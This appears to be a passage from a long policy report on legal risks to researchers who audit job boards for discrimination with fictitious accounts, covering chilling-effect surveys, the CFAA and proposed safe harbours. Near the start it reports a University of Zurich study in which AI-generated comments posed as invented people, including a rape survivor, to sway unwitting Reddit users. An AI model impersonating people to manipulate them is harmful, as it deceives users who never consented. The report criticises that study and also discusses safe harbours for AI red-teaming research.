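Spotify's dispute with a group of Swedish researchers is closer to a fictitious-account test, because the researchers used software to pose as listeners. Urman and colleagues report that Spotify threatened them with legal action for breaching its terms after they revealed that the company had once used pirated music. The timing suggests that the revelation bothered Spotify at least as much as the method. The researchers still published their book in 2019.

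Reddit had a better reason to object to a University of Zurich study that tested whether AI could change people's minds. Over several months, the researchers' software posted more than 1,700 comments in a debating forum whose users did not know they were in an experiment. It posed as invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. After the researchers disclosed this in April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts and said it would send formal legal demands to the researchers and the university.

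The researchers pointed to their ethics committee's approval and the study's social value, but apologised and did not publish. Reddit objected to the manipulation of its users, and many academics agreed. The accountancy study would deceive far fewer people, and much less intimately, particularly if it labelled the profiles as fictitious. A job board could still make the same complaint if recruiters spent time on people who don't exist.

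### Why a threat can work without a good claim

A threatening letter costs a company very little to send, but the recipient may need a lawyer to answer it. Suppose a job board's contract claim has a 5% chance of winning $10,000. The expected damages are $500, but defending the case until a judge dismisses it could easily cost $50,000. A researcher who thinks only about money would give up the study even if she were 95% sure it was lawful. When X sued CCDH, CCDH won in less than eight months but was still defending its victory more than three years after the suit began.

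Researchers can also be personally at risk, because whoever clicks "I agree" to a site's terms may be the party to that contract. Universities do not always defend students or researchers on short-term contracts as readily as they defend professors. Urman and colleagues point out that early-career researchers may depend on their next employment contract for their income and their right to stay in the country. A company can also accuse a researcher of scientific misconduct, which may do lasting damage to her reputation even if the university finds nothing wrong.

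University lawyers often block a project before any company objects to it. They gain nothing by approving work that might lead to a lawsuit, and in Urman and colleagues' experience they typically refuse permission to collect data. Ethics boards tend to say that the legal question is outside their competence. Some researchers then go ahead without formal approval because others have done the same work safely, but this makes it harder to ask the university for help if a company threatens legal action.

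A job board can close an account without having a legal claim that a court would accept. If it removes a team's fictitious accountant profiles in the second week of a month-long test, the team loses the remaining rankings and may be unable to use the ones it has already collected. The team cannot simply register again, because opening new accounts after a ban is the conduct hardest to defend under the CFAA. A researcher who used her own LinkedIn profile could also lose her professional contacts.

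Free legal help makes threats less effective. EFF offers it to some researchers, and the Knight Institute represented Edelson and McCoy, who kept their extension running for months after Facebook's deadline.

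## How much research the legal risk prevents

Legal risk stops some studies and changes others, but nobody knows how many. Lawyers use the term "chilling effect" when people give up lawful activity for fear of legal consequences. There appears to be no published survey of job-board auditors about this, so the evidence comes from related fields, mainly social media research and computer security.

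### Surveys and interviews

The most relevant survey question comes from Denmark. The Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy's *Access Denied* (2025) reports 222 researchers' answers from 2024. Asked whether they had avoided any data-collection methods or study designs for fear of breaking a very large platform's terms of service, 44% said yes, 46% said no and 10% did not know. In the same survey, 43% had been unsure whether one of their projects broke the terms. The 44% doesn't measure how many researchers abandoned studies, because it includes any who switched methods, for example by asking volunteers for their data instead of scraping it.

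Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, interviewed 36 researchers with experience of legal risk in the US or UK, who described 130 projects and incidents over three decades. They also interviewed eight professionals who help researchers in legal trouble. In a summary of the findings, *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report that some researchers abandoned projects, withheld results or avoided whole subjects, while others carried on. Participants mentioned contract law far more often than any other legal risk, with the CFAA second. This is consistent with the risks of testing with fictitious accounts, which almost always breaks a site's terms but may well not violate the CFAA.

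*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists who cover cybersecurity or cybercrime. About half had received a legal threat, and 63% of those did not retract or change their work. Of all respondents, 44% said fear of threats had affected what they did. That figure is a poor guide to how many people fear a company's lawyers, because the question also covered threats from criminals and many respondents study criminal gangs.

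The survey that advocates cite most often is about X. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an association of researchers who study technology companies, ran it in 2023 at the request of Reuters. The 167 researchers surveyed had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of X. Most of the researchers cited a fear that X would sue them, according to Samuel (2025), in *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action*. The total includes studies that went ahead in another form, so it doesn't show that 100 studies were lost.

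### Examples given to the appeals courts

Groups that wanted a narrow reading of the CFAA gave further examples in their briefs in the Ryanair and Perplexity appeals, but they chose those examples to support their side. The press was divided, and the News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

In the Ryanair appeal, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025) described two voting-software studies that researchers completed but changed because of legal risk. MIT researchers who found flaws in the Voatz voting app consulted a university law clinic and told the Department of Homeland Security first, partly to protect themselves from retaliation. Researchers who examined Democracy Live's online voting system found that an attacker could alter votes without detection. They did not test the system fully, because entering non-public parts of the server "might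 raise legal issues".

The brief also relied on 2018 interviews with 20 security researchers. Ten considered the CFAA a primary source of risk, and at least six of those ten avoided some or all research that might fall under it. The interviewers, Joseph Lorenzo Hall and Stan Adams of the Center for Democracy & Technology, found participants partly by asking the first few to suggest others, according to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*. The interviews took place before *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, which both reduced the risk the participants described.

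The brief told the court that "many researchers already refrain" from discrimination research to avoid prosecution, but its evidence does not fully support that claim. It cited a 2019 paper by Raji and Buolamwini, quoting a passage which argues that legal risks had led much audit research to study how users perceive or respond to bias instead of challenging companies directly. The passage is evidence that researchers chose different questions, but it does not show that they gave up studies.

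The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2025) mostly cited investigations that reporters had finished. In one, ProPublica found that The Princeton Review charged more for test preparation in Asian communities. These examples show what a broad CFAA could put at risk, but also that reporters were doing the work anyway.

In the Perplexity appeal, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and four other organisations quoted a 2013 letter to Congress in which computer security experts wrote, "Some of us have jettisoned work due to legal threats or fears." The quoted passage doesn't identify any project, and the letter is 13 years old. The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute relied on the survey about X and added that the affected studies included work on child safety.

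No court tested this evidence in either appeal. The Ryanair case ended in a business deal, and the Ninth Circuit decided the Perplexity appeal on the question of who had accessed Amazon's computers. None of the abandoned or altered projects described in the briefs was an audit of a hiring site.

### How legal risk changes a study

A study can lose much of its value without anyone cancelling it. The university team in the accountancy study could first run into trouble with its own university's lawyers. One of Park and Thomas's participants said university lawyers "are there to protect the university". Others had received strong support, but the participants' experiences were more negative than positive overall. According to *Above the Parapets*, a summary by the advocacy group disclose.io, researchers who hired their own lawyers were overwhelmingly positive about it, but a graduate student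 may not be able to afford one.

The easiest compromise is to drop the logged-in stage. The team could still copy public vacancies and publish a paper about what employers ask of accountants, but it would learn nothing about how the board ranks women. It could also test a language model on invented résumés without using a job board, as several recent studies of hiring bias have done. Legal caution may be one reason for that choice, but such tests are also cheap and quick, so their popularity is weak evidence of a chilling effect.

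A cautious team might instead keep the method but create fewer fictitious candidates. None of these surveys reports how often that happens. A team that sends 1,350 applications per group has an 80% chance of detecting a gap between reply rates of 10% and 7%. If it sends half as many, that chance falls to about 51%. When the study misses the gap, readers could mistake the lack of a statistically significant difference for evidence of equal treatment.

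Fraud law can also complicate a study's design, as Xiao and colleagues found when they planned to test age-verification systems with simple disguises and various identity cards. A team auditing a job board could have the same problem if it needs an employer account that requires identification.

Some results come out late or not at all. A security researcher told Doe and Whittaker about delaying publication after a legal threat because the employer did not want a fight. One of Park and Thomas's participants withdrew a conference talk. In *Copyright's Obstacles to Quantitative Research*, Aufderheide, Butler and Anastacio surveyed researchers in several countries who analyse large collections of text and data. They also found that projects were delayed or redesigned, which they attribute to high prices, restrictive terms of use and laws on copyright, privacy and hacking. Journals can add to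 the problem because, according to Brookings' *6 principles for independent research in a digital world*, editors are often wary of papers based on contentious data.

### Why the missing studies are hard to count

An abandoned study usually leaves no public record. If a doctoral student suggests testing a job board with fictitious accounts and her supervisor advises against it, there may be no ethics application or email to find later. She may not remember dropping the idea as a legal decision, especially if she went on to a project she liked better.

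Surveys can exaggerate the problem because people who have experienced it are more likely to answer. Suppose legal risk has deterred 100 of 1,000 researchers. If half of those 100 answer a survey but only a tenth of the other 900 do, 50 of the 140 replies will come from deterred researchers. Legal risk would then appear to have deterred 36% of researchers, when the true figure is 10%.

Doe and Whittaker warn about this bias in their own sample. Park, in *Research on legal risk experiences*, asked for volunteers who had experienced legal risk or had only had to think seriously about it. That is a sensible way to learn what legal risk is like, but it can't show how common it is. There is also a bias in the other direction, because people who left the field are harder to reach and some who settled a dispute may have agreed not to discuss it.

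Even with a perfect sample, it would be hard to separate the effect of legal risk from other causes. X's case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate began in July 2023, a few months before Reuters reported the survey. But that April the company, then called Twitter, had deactivated developer accounts set up under its old policy, which stalled numerous projects, as *Web Scraping for Research* (2024) notes. Its data interface had been free to researchers and can now cost more than $42,000 a month, according to Samuel. A researcher who dropped a study of X that autumn could honestly have blamed either the lawsuit or the loss of data access. The UK government's *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services* lists both the loss of data tools and the legal risk of scraping as causes of the same decline in independent research.

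The Danish figures have the same problem. Half the researchers had avoided particular platforms because they could not get the data, and a third had redesigned a project for that reason. The published figures do not show how much these groups overlap with the 44% who avoided methods because of the terms.

A lack of funding may prevent more research than legal risk does. Samuel reports that in the Coalition's 2025 survey of 91 researchers on six continents, nearly nine in ten named funding as their biggest challenge. By May 2025, the US government had ended more than 1,600 National Science Foundation grants.

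Researchers also have political reasons to avoid studying discrimination. Ithaka S+R's *Monitoring State and Federal Policy Impacts on Research Practices* surveyed 4,003 US researchers, 20% of whom had avoided certain topics because of state laws and policies. The figure was 29% in states that restrict teaching or programmes on "divisive concepts", a label that often covers race and sex. A professor in one of those states who drops an audit of racial bias may not have considered the risk of legal action by the job board. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2026) has also warned that government investigations can intimidate researchers. Changing the CFAA or a site's terms would not remove that legal risk.

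Unlike research on social media, fictitious-account tests of job boards never depended on an official data interface, so the interface closures of 2023 and 2024 can't explain why a researcher would abandon one. Technical obstacles still can, because if a board requires a separate phone number for each account, a test with 200 candidates needs 200 numbers, and a small team may give up for practical reasons.

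### Whether few lawsuits means little deterrence

A sceptic could argue that the fear is out of proportion to the danger. No job board is known to have sued an academic over a discrimination audit, and researchers still publish these audits, including a 2025 study of LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters. Even Mislove and Wilson, who sued the government over the CFAA, testified that they did not personally fear prosecution. The law has also moved in researchers' favour since 2021, at least on the CFAA. In Doe and Whittaker's sample, most people who received legal threats did not change their work.

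The small number of lawsuits doesn't show whether legal risk deters researchers. Deterrence would produce few suits, as is often argued, because companies have no reason to sue people who have already given up. But there would also be few suits if companies didn't mind being audited.

The number of lawsuits means little without the number of risky studies, and nobody has published a count of fictitious-account tests on US job boards. Suppose researchers have run ten such tests and no board has sued. Even if each test carried a 26% chance of a lawsuit, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. A hundred tests without a lawsuit would be much more reassuring, because a risk of only about 3% per test would give the same 5% chance.

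Counting court cases would miss most of the legal threats researchers face. Among the people in Doe and Whittaker's survey who reported legal threats to themselves or their employers, 69% had received a formal demand or letter and only 8% reported a lawsuit.

The methods used in published audits are loosely consistent with legal risk deterring US researchers from the methods most likely to break a site's terms. The 2025 study of LinkedIn used no invented candidates, and the audit from the same year that did use them was conducted on job boards in China. But two studies are far too few to show a trend, and Chinese boards were also attractive because users declare their gender.

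This evidence makes it reasonable to believe that legal risk often changes how researchers work and sometimes stops their research. Any estimate of the share of job-board audits it prevents would be a guess.

### Data that could separate the explanations

Universities could provide the missing total of proposed audits. If ethics boards and legal clinics kept anonymous records of every proposal and the reason for each change or withdrawal, someone could count how many audits failed because of legal advice and how many because of money. The records would still miss ideas that nobody submitted. A survey could find some of those by asking a random sample of researchers which project they last dropped and the main reason, instead of whether legal risk had ever affected them.

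Changes in the law offer another test. Before *Van Buren*, the appeals courts for California and New York already read the CFAA narrowly, while the one for Georgia read it broadly. The 2021 decision therefore changed more for researchers in Georgia. If fear of the CFAA had been holding them back, audits that break terms of service should have increased more there than in California. The end of free data from Twitter affected both states, so it should not create a difference between them. The comparison would be imperfect because a researcher in Georgia can be sued in California. It also would not measure the effect of contract law, which *Van Buren* did not change and which worried Park and Thomas's participants most.

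An experiment could isolate the effect of the contract risk. Researchers would all read the same proposal for a fictitious-account test, and a randomly chosen half would also learn that the job board had promised in writing not to sue. Comparing how many in each half said they would run the test would show how much the threat of a lawsuit affects their stated plans, though they might act differently in practice. Job boards could also publish how many letters they send to researchers and how many research accounts they close.

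## Proposed and existing safe harbours for good-faith audits

A safe harbour is a law or promise, such as a written promise not to sue, that shields conduct from legal claims if stated conditions are met. The United States has no general safe harbour for auditing job boards. The closest thing is the Justice Department's charging policy, which restrains federal prosecutors but not companies. Congress could create a safe harbour by statute, and senators have circulated drafts since 2021. The European Union has instead given researchers a legal right to public data from the largest websites, including LinkedIn.

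### What a safe harbour has to settle

How much a safe harbour helps auditors depends partly on who qualifies. One limited to university staff would exclude journalists and campaign groups such as Global Witness, whose tests persuaded the Dutch and French equality bodies.

A safe harbour's usefulness also depends on which conduct it covers. Permission to scrape public pages would help with stage one of the accountancy study, but the team already has good defences there. The team needs protection more in stage two, which depends on fictitious accounts.

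A company's safe harbour also depends on which claims it bars. If a board waived only breach of contract, it could still sue under the CFAA, the Texas computer-access statute or section 1201. A company also can't waive claims that belong to someone else, such as an employer who interviewed a fictitious candidate, and it can't bind a prosecutor.

In return for a safe harbour, researchers accept duties, usually to protect personal data and avoid harming users. If the company they are testing decides whether they have met those duties, they may lose the protection just when they publish something it dislikes.

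### Promises by companies

In August 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute wrote to Facebook on behalf of five journalists and researchers, asking it to add a safe harbour to its terms of service and proposing wording. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explained at the time that the change would have allowed scraping and test accounts for fictional users, subject to strong privacy protections.

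Facebook considered the request for months and refused. According to *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*, by Abdo, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), the company said it could not tell good-faith uses of these tools from bad-faith ones. Facebook had acknowledged that its terms "sometimes get in the way of" important research. Two years after the request, it sent its cease-and-desist letter to the New York University researchers.

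AI companies have been somewhat more willing to offer safe harbours. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked them for two commitments. One is a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to threaten or sue good-faith researchers who follow its published rules. The company would treat their access as authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws, bring no section 1201 claim, and waive any conflicting terms of service.

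Longpre and colleagues also proposed a technical safe harbour to protect researchers' accounts. A company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, offer a transparent appeal, and reinstate accounts it had closed by mistake. It would also agree not to restrict research because the results might hurt its interests. They proposed this because, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research.

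Several AI companies already had safe harbours for security testing, but Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbour was that companies give up this discretion. After reading an early draft of their proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though the researchers still found its scope unclear.

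The technical half of the proposal, which would protect researchers' accounts, matters at least as much to auditors of job boards as the legal half, because a board that has promised never to sue can still close their accounts. But the board has to know which accounts to protect. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits approve researchers, whose use the company could then trace to the approving organisation. A job board that could trace test accounts this way could also rank them differently from real ones.

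An independent body could hold a sealed list of the study's test accounts. If the board closed some of them as suspected fakes, the body could confirm that they belonged to an approved study and ask the board to restore them. The board would then know about those accounts, so the team might have to discard any rankings those accounts were shown afterwards, but it would still be better off than if it had lost every account.

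### HackerOne's 2026 statement

HackerOne, a security-testing company, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research on January 20, 2026. Its customers can adopt it alongside an earlier one for ordinary security research, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026).

A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* gives good-faith research a limited exemption from conflicting terms of service. It agrees not to sue or report the researcher, including for bypassing technical protections. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will, on request, take steps to make it known that the research was in good faith.

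HackerOne's definition suits discrimination audits better than the Justice Department's policy on security research does. Besides flaws and vulnerabilities, it includes an "unintended outcome", which could describe a biased ranking.

An audit can still fall outside this safe harbour in several ways. The researcher must use the findings primarily to promote the "security or safety" of the system or its users, and a board could argue that unfair ranking is not a safety problem. The promise covers research reported to the company while its programme is active, so a team that goes straight to a newspaper may have no protection. It also covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If a board's matching tool runs on another firm's language model, the board's promise does not bind that firm.

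The statement does not commit the company to keeping accounts open, and it names no independent judge of good faith. Researchers unsure whether the policy covers something are supposed to ask the company first. That works reasonably well for a software bug, but an auditor who describes a planned test in advance gives the board a chance to prepare.

### Whether any job board has made such a promise

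No job board appears to have published a safe harbour for discrimination audits. The closest equivalent is the separate research agreement mentioned in LinkedIn's terms, and LinkedIn decides who gets one.

A job board that expected to do well might want to offer researchers a safe harbour, because it would risk little and independent tests would be more convincing than an audit it had paid for. A board with a serious problem has the most reason to refuse. If only confident boards took part, published audits would make the industry look fairer than it is. Voluntary safe harbours are still useful to researchers studying a board that offers one, but they are a poor basis for measuring discrimination across job boards.

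### The 2022 model bill

A statute could protect researchers even from companies that would never agree to a safe harbour. Abdo and colleagues, four of whom worked at the Knight Institute, attached a draft bill to their 2022 paper. It would bar civil claims and criminal liability for collecting covered information from a platform as part of a research or newsgathering project that met the bill's conditions.

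The draft bases protection on the project, not the person's profession, so a graduate student, a reporter and an unpaid volunteer would qualify on the same terms. It takes this approach because useful investigations often come from people without credentials, "journalist" is hard to define, and a narrow legal definition might violate the First Amendment.

The safe harbour expressly covers automated collection, data donated by users, and research accounts. Abdo and colleagues explain that research accounts include those designed to show how a platform responds to users of different perceived races or genders, as in a fictitious-account test. The researcher would need to take reasonable measures to protect users' privacy and avoid misleading them, and could not materially burden the platform's operation.

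The FTC would write the detailed rules within 180 days, and courts would decide disputes. Researchers who relied on the safe harbour would have to show that they had met its conditions, and might still have to pay a lawyer to do so. But they would be arguing over a known list of requirements rather than over what *Power Ventures* means after *Van Buren*.

### The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act

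Senators Chris Coons, Rob Portman and Amy Klobuchar included the institute's text, with small changes, in a draft of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA). According to Tech Policy Press' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate*, sponsors released the first draft in 2021, introduced the bill in 2022 and reintroduced it in 2023.

The safe harbour in the 2023 version bars all civil claims and criminal liability, as the 2022 model does, and expressly covers research accounts. Under the bill, information does not lose its "publicly available" status merely because a person has to log in to see it. The FTC would have had a year to define the main terms, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

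Coons and Bill Cassidy introduced the current version of the *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (US Senate, 2025), S. 3292, on December 1, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. David McCormick joined as a third sponsor in January 2026. As of August 2026, the bill was still at the introduced stage, with no recorded vote. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

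*Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026), from Senator Coons's office, lists endorsements from Mozilla, the American Psychological Association and others. A Knight Institute witness also urged the Senate commerce committee to pass safe harbours for researchers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Senate Commerce Hearing on 30 Years of Section 230*. The bill has had support in each Congress since 2022 but has not become law.

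The 2025 safe harbour is narrower than the 2023 version in one respect. The 2023 text barred civil claims by anyone, as well as criminal charges, whereas PRIA's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, a legislation tracker's summary, describes protection from lawsuits by platforms. The summary refers only to "allowed digital methods", which probably include research accounts, since the 2023 version and a separate 2025 proposal by Coons both name such accounts.

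PATA would also let researchers obtain data without collecting it themselves. Researchers at US universities and nonprofits could submit projects to the National Science Foundation, and platforms would have to supply data for those it approved. A team might get LinkedIn's actual rankings this way, without using fake accountant profiles, but it would have to trust that the data was complete. Abdo and colleagues give this as a reason to protect independent collection as well, noting that Facebook's archive of political advertisements had missed tens of thousands of them.

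### The Coons amendment

In 2025 Coons also drafted an amendment that would add a safe harbour to S. 1829, a bill on the sexual exploitation of children. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported the bill with an amendment on June 26, 2025 (US Senate, *Strengthening Transparency and Obligations to Protect Children Suffering from Abuse and Mistreatment*, 2025). It is unclear whether the committee adopted Coons's text, so it is best treated as a draft.

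The wording is still worth studying because it is more precise than the earlier versions. It covers information "recommended, targeted, or otherwise amplified or de-amplified" to a research account, which describes well what an audit of a job board records. It also defines the main terms, so researchers could probably rely on it before any regulations existed. Under the 2022 and 2023 texts, they would have had to wait for the FTC to define even the permitted methods.

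The amendment bars claims by a platform or its owner "in any proceeding". That phrase would probably include arbitration, where Indeed sends most disputes with US users. A deceived employer could still sue. Under the amendment, data collection that meets its terms is not, by itself, access without authorization or in excess of it. That should protect researchers from criminal charges under the CFAA. The amendment gives no general immunity from prosecution, however, and would not protect them from fraud charges or from state laws that depend on something other than authorization, such as consent.

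| Text | Services covered | Fictitious accounts | Claims barred | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abdo and colleagues, 2022 | Services for public interaction between users | Yes | All civil claims and criminal liability for the collection | Model bill |
| PATA, 2023 | Platforms with at least 50 million monthly US users | Yes | All civil claims and criminal liability for the collection | Lapsed |
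| Coons amendment, 2025 | Sites that are mainly forums for users' content | Yes | The platform's claims, plus a CFAA clarification | Draft |
| PATA, 2025 | Platforms with at least 50 million monthly US users | Probably | The platform's lawsuits | In committee, no recorded vote by August 2026 |

### Whether the bills would reach job boards

These bills cover fictitious accounts but were written with social media in mind, so they may not cover fictitious accounts on job boards.

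LinkedIn is a social network and fits the definitions fairly well, but Indeed is a harder case. Under the Coons amendment, a platform must "predominantly" provide a community forum for content such as videos, images and games. Employers write the advertisements on Indeed, but few people would call it a community forum. PATA's current definition requires user accounts, user-created content and a service that mainly provides user interaction and advertising. Indeed treats every listing as advertising, so a researcher could argue that it qualifies, but the bill would not cover a board with fewer than 50 million monthly US users.

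The amendment's definition of public information creates another problem for résumé searches. Information is not public if the person it concerns has restricted it to "a specific audience" or has kept a default setting that does so. A job seeker who lets only employers find her résumé has arguably restricted it this way. The team could record where its own invented candidates ranked, since it chose their settings, but it might not be able to record the real candidates around them.

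Congress could solve most of this by adding employment services to the definition of a platform and treating search rankings as covered information, which none of the four texts expressly does.

State legislatures could create a partial safe harbour by limiting contract claims under state law and narrowing their computer-crime statutes, which would be particularly useful in Texas. They could not prevent a company from suing under the CFAA or section 1201, because those are federal laws.

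### The European right of access

Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give researchers access, without undue delay, to data that is publicly accessible on their sites. This includes real-time data where technically possible.

Applicants don't have to work at a university. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to keep the data secure, and request only the data their project needs. They may use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU. The Act's list of these risks includes harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, so a study of whether LinkedIn shows women in Berlin different vacancies from men could qualify.

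The right does not include permission to open fictitious accounts, and it covers only public data, which would probably exclude the rankings that LinkedIn shows to paying recruiters. Another part of Article 40 lets researchers request non-public data if a national regulator approves them and their project. LinkedIn's regulator is in Ireland, where the company has its European headquarters. A team could request ranking data this way, but it would have to rely on what LinkedIn handed over.

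The article is of limited help to US researchers. It does not require applicants to be based in the EU, but their research has to concern risks there. A finding about LinkedIn in Germany would be a good reason to look for the same problem in Ohio, but would not show that it exists there, since the data and perhaps the software could differ.

### Why it reaches LinkedIn but not smaller boards

These duties apply only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large. The threshold is 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million monthly users. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, names LinkedIn among the designated services and notes that the Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026. LinkedIn appears to be the only job board on the list.

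A board can dominate a national labour market and stay far below the threshold. If everyone in the Netherlands used the same board every month, it would have about 18 million users. National authorities would still enforce the Act's other rules, but Article 40 would not require the board to give researchers data.

The threshold is a poor guide to where hiring discrimination occurs. A board with two million users that fills most nursing vacancies in one country may affect more nurses than LinkedIn does. The threshold does make sense for a law aimed at risks to the whole EU, and a small company might struggle to process applications from researchers.

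### Enforcement against X

The European Commission fined X €120 million on December 5, 2025, in its first decision that a company had breached the Digital Services Act. The fine included €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The rest was for misleading blue checkmarks and a poor advertising archive.

Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* describes four complaints the Commission examined. The complaints were that X had interpreted the eligibility rules too strictly, run an inadequate review process, limited how much data researchers could collect and for how long, and prohibited independent access, including scraping. The Commission found a breach on all of these except the length of access. The Commission's evidence included exchanges and interviews with more than 20 researchers and experts.

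The decision's treatment of scraping could matter most for job boards. Pingen also reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that X's terms of service barred independent collection of public information. The Commission therefore did not think X could satisfy Article 40(12) by offering an official application process while forbidding all other access. LinkedIn bans scraping in similar language. It can argue that its agreement allows separate permission for research, but after this decision it would need to show that eligible researchers can get that permission in practice.

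X had 90 working days to fix the problems with research access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. On July 15, 2026, the Commission accepted X's proposed corrective measures, as Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports. The measures cover researcher access, and X has six months to carry them out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). The deadline is therefore about mid-January 2027, more than a year after the fine.

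X is also trying to overturn the fine, and the US government announced in September 2026 that it would join the case on X's side (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*). Until the EU's courts rule, the Commission's view of scraping bans is only a regulator's view, though the Commission can impose large fines.

### Personal data and the Cambridge Analytica objection

When the Knight Institute made its request to Facebook, CJR's *Should journalists and researchers get a special exemption from Facebook's rules?* (2018) noted that automated collection and fake accounts were also the methods behind two of the company's worst scandals, Cambridge Analytica and the Russian "troll farm" that posed as ordinary users.

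The Cambridge Analytica case is a fair objection to any safe harbour that depends on credentials, because the person who collected the data was an academic. It is a weaker objection to the 2022 model, which protects information only if the researcher uses it to inform the public. Under that model, the academic would have lost his protection by giving the data to Cambridge Analytica.

A lawsuit cannot undo a data leak, so collecting less data is the stronger safeguard. The Coons amendment requires reasonable measures to avoid gathering identifying information that a project does not need. In the accountancy study, the team could save the positions of its own fictitious candidates and record everyone else only as "other", so that a stolen file would reveal nothing about a real person.

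Abdo and colleagues also compare the problem to medical research. The US Congress judged that research valuable enough to let researchers use very sensitive health records under certain conditions, mostly with patients' consent but sometimes without it. Job seekers' résumés are sensitive too, but it would be odd if the law let researchers use medical records and gave them no way to study how a website ranks job candidates.

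### Time wasted by applicants and employers

The model bill covers people's time in less detail. It requires researchers to take reasonable measures to avoid misleading users and leaves the FTC to define those measures. This condition could be easy or nearly impossible to meet, depending on what the researchers are testing.

Researchers can label their profiles as fictitious when they test ranking software, as Mislove and Wilson promised to do, but not when they test employers. Recruiters who read the label lose only a few seconds.

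If employers spent one minute on each application, the 36,880 applications that Braun and colleagues sent took them about 615 hours in total, or about four minutes for each of the 9,220 advertisements answered. Whether that is acceptable is partly a moral question, but it seems a small burden for reliable evidence of discrimination.

Fictitious vacancies are harder to defend, because an unemployed person may spend an evening applying for a job that does not exist and has more to lose from the wasted effort than a company does. A sensible rule would allow such vacancies only with a clear warning in the job title.

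Invented candidates can also push real ones down the search results. If the team put all its profiles in one city and 20 of them reached the first 50 results, a recruiter who stopped there would see 30 real accountants instead of 50. Spreading the pairs across cities and weeks would nearly remove the problem. An FTC rule could require this, since the main burden on the researchers would be the extra time.

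### Server load

A platform can reasonably object to software that slows its site for everyone, and all the drafts address this concern. The 2022 model and the 2023 bill exclude projects that materially burden a platform, and the Coons amendment directs the Commerce Department to address the issue in regulations.

One university team does not burden a large job board, but a safe harbour could attract many teams. If 1,000 teams each copied 500 pages, the board would serve 500,000 extra pages a night, even though every team followed the rule.

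Under the 2022 proposal, a company could still limit how fast anyone collects data and add new technical barriers, but it could not sue a compliant researcher for getting past them. A job board could also publish its vacancies as a daily file, which would satisfy most researchers who want only the advertisements and would be much cheaper to serve.

### Commercial scrapers posing as researchers

Facebook's reason for refusing the 2018 request is somewhat persuasive, because anyone can call a project research, and a data seller would have a motive to do so.

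The drafts address this by limiting what people can do with the data. A company like Proxycurl, which sold information about LinkedIn members, would not qualify for protection because selling profiles to customers is not informing the public, so the platform could still sue it under its terms of service. Anyone claiming protection also has to prove compliance, so a seller could not qualify simply by calling itself a research institute.

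A more careful company could publish a free report on accountants' salaries and quietly use the same data to build a recruitment product. This would break the condition on use, but the job board might discover it only by suing and demanding the company's internal documents. Advance approval by a university or regulator would stop some of these schemes earlier, but it would also slow down honest researchers and exclude people no institution will vouch for.

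The objection therefore supports conditions and record-keeping, but not a complete ban on research. Platforms already have to investigate scrapers before suing them, and a safe harbour would add one more thing to investigate.

### Stage two under the 2022 model bill

Suppose Congress had passed the 2022 model and the FTC had issued its rules. The university team wants to register 100 pairs of fictitious accountants, open an employer account, and record for a month how the board ranks them.

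The safe harbour applies only if the job board facilitates "public interactions" between users. A professional network with public profiles and posts meets this condition, but a résumé database that only paying employers can search may not, because its users interact in private. A team auditing such a database could be unprotected regardless of its conduct.

The safe harbour covers automated collection and research accounts, but the team must use each account only for the project and only for as long as the project needs it. The 200 candidate accounts meet this test if the team deletes them when the project ends. The team should open a separate recruitment account, because the university's ordinary one would not meet the test.

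Rankings are not excluded from the covered information merely because the team has to log in to see them. The model does not address pages that require payment or proof that the user is an employer, and the job board would argue that such pages are not public. The FTC could settle the point by adding rankings to the list of covered information, provided that collecting them did not unduly burden users' privacy.

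The team wants to tell the public whether a hiring website disadvantages women, which is clearly a matter of public concern.

The model is unexpectedly strict about how the team may use the data. The team may use the information only to inform the public, so it could publish its findings but perhaps not give the raw rankings to a woman who was suing the board. It also may not provide the information to a "government entity". Read literally, that would stop the team from sending its data to the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. It could even be a problem for a public university, which is part of a state government and would normally store the data on its own servers. This restriction was meant to prevent surveillance, and the 2023 bill left it out. A version for discrimination audits should leave it out too, or at least limit it to information about identifiable people.

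To protect privacy, the team saves only the positions of its own candidates and discards the names of real ones. It still has to secure the file, but a breach would expose little personal data.

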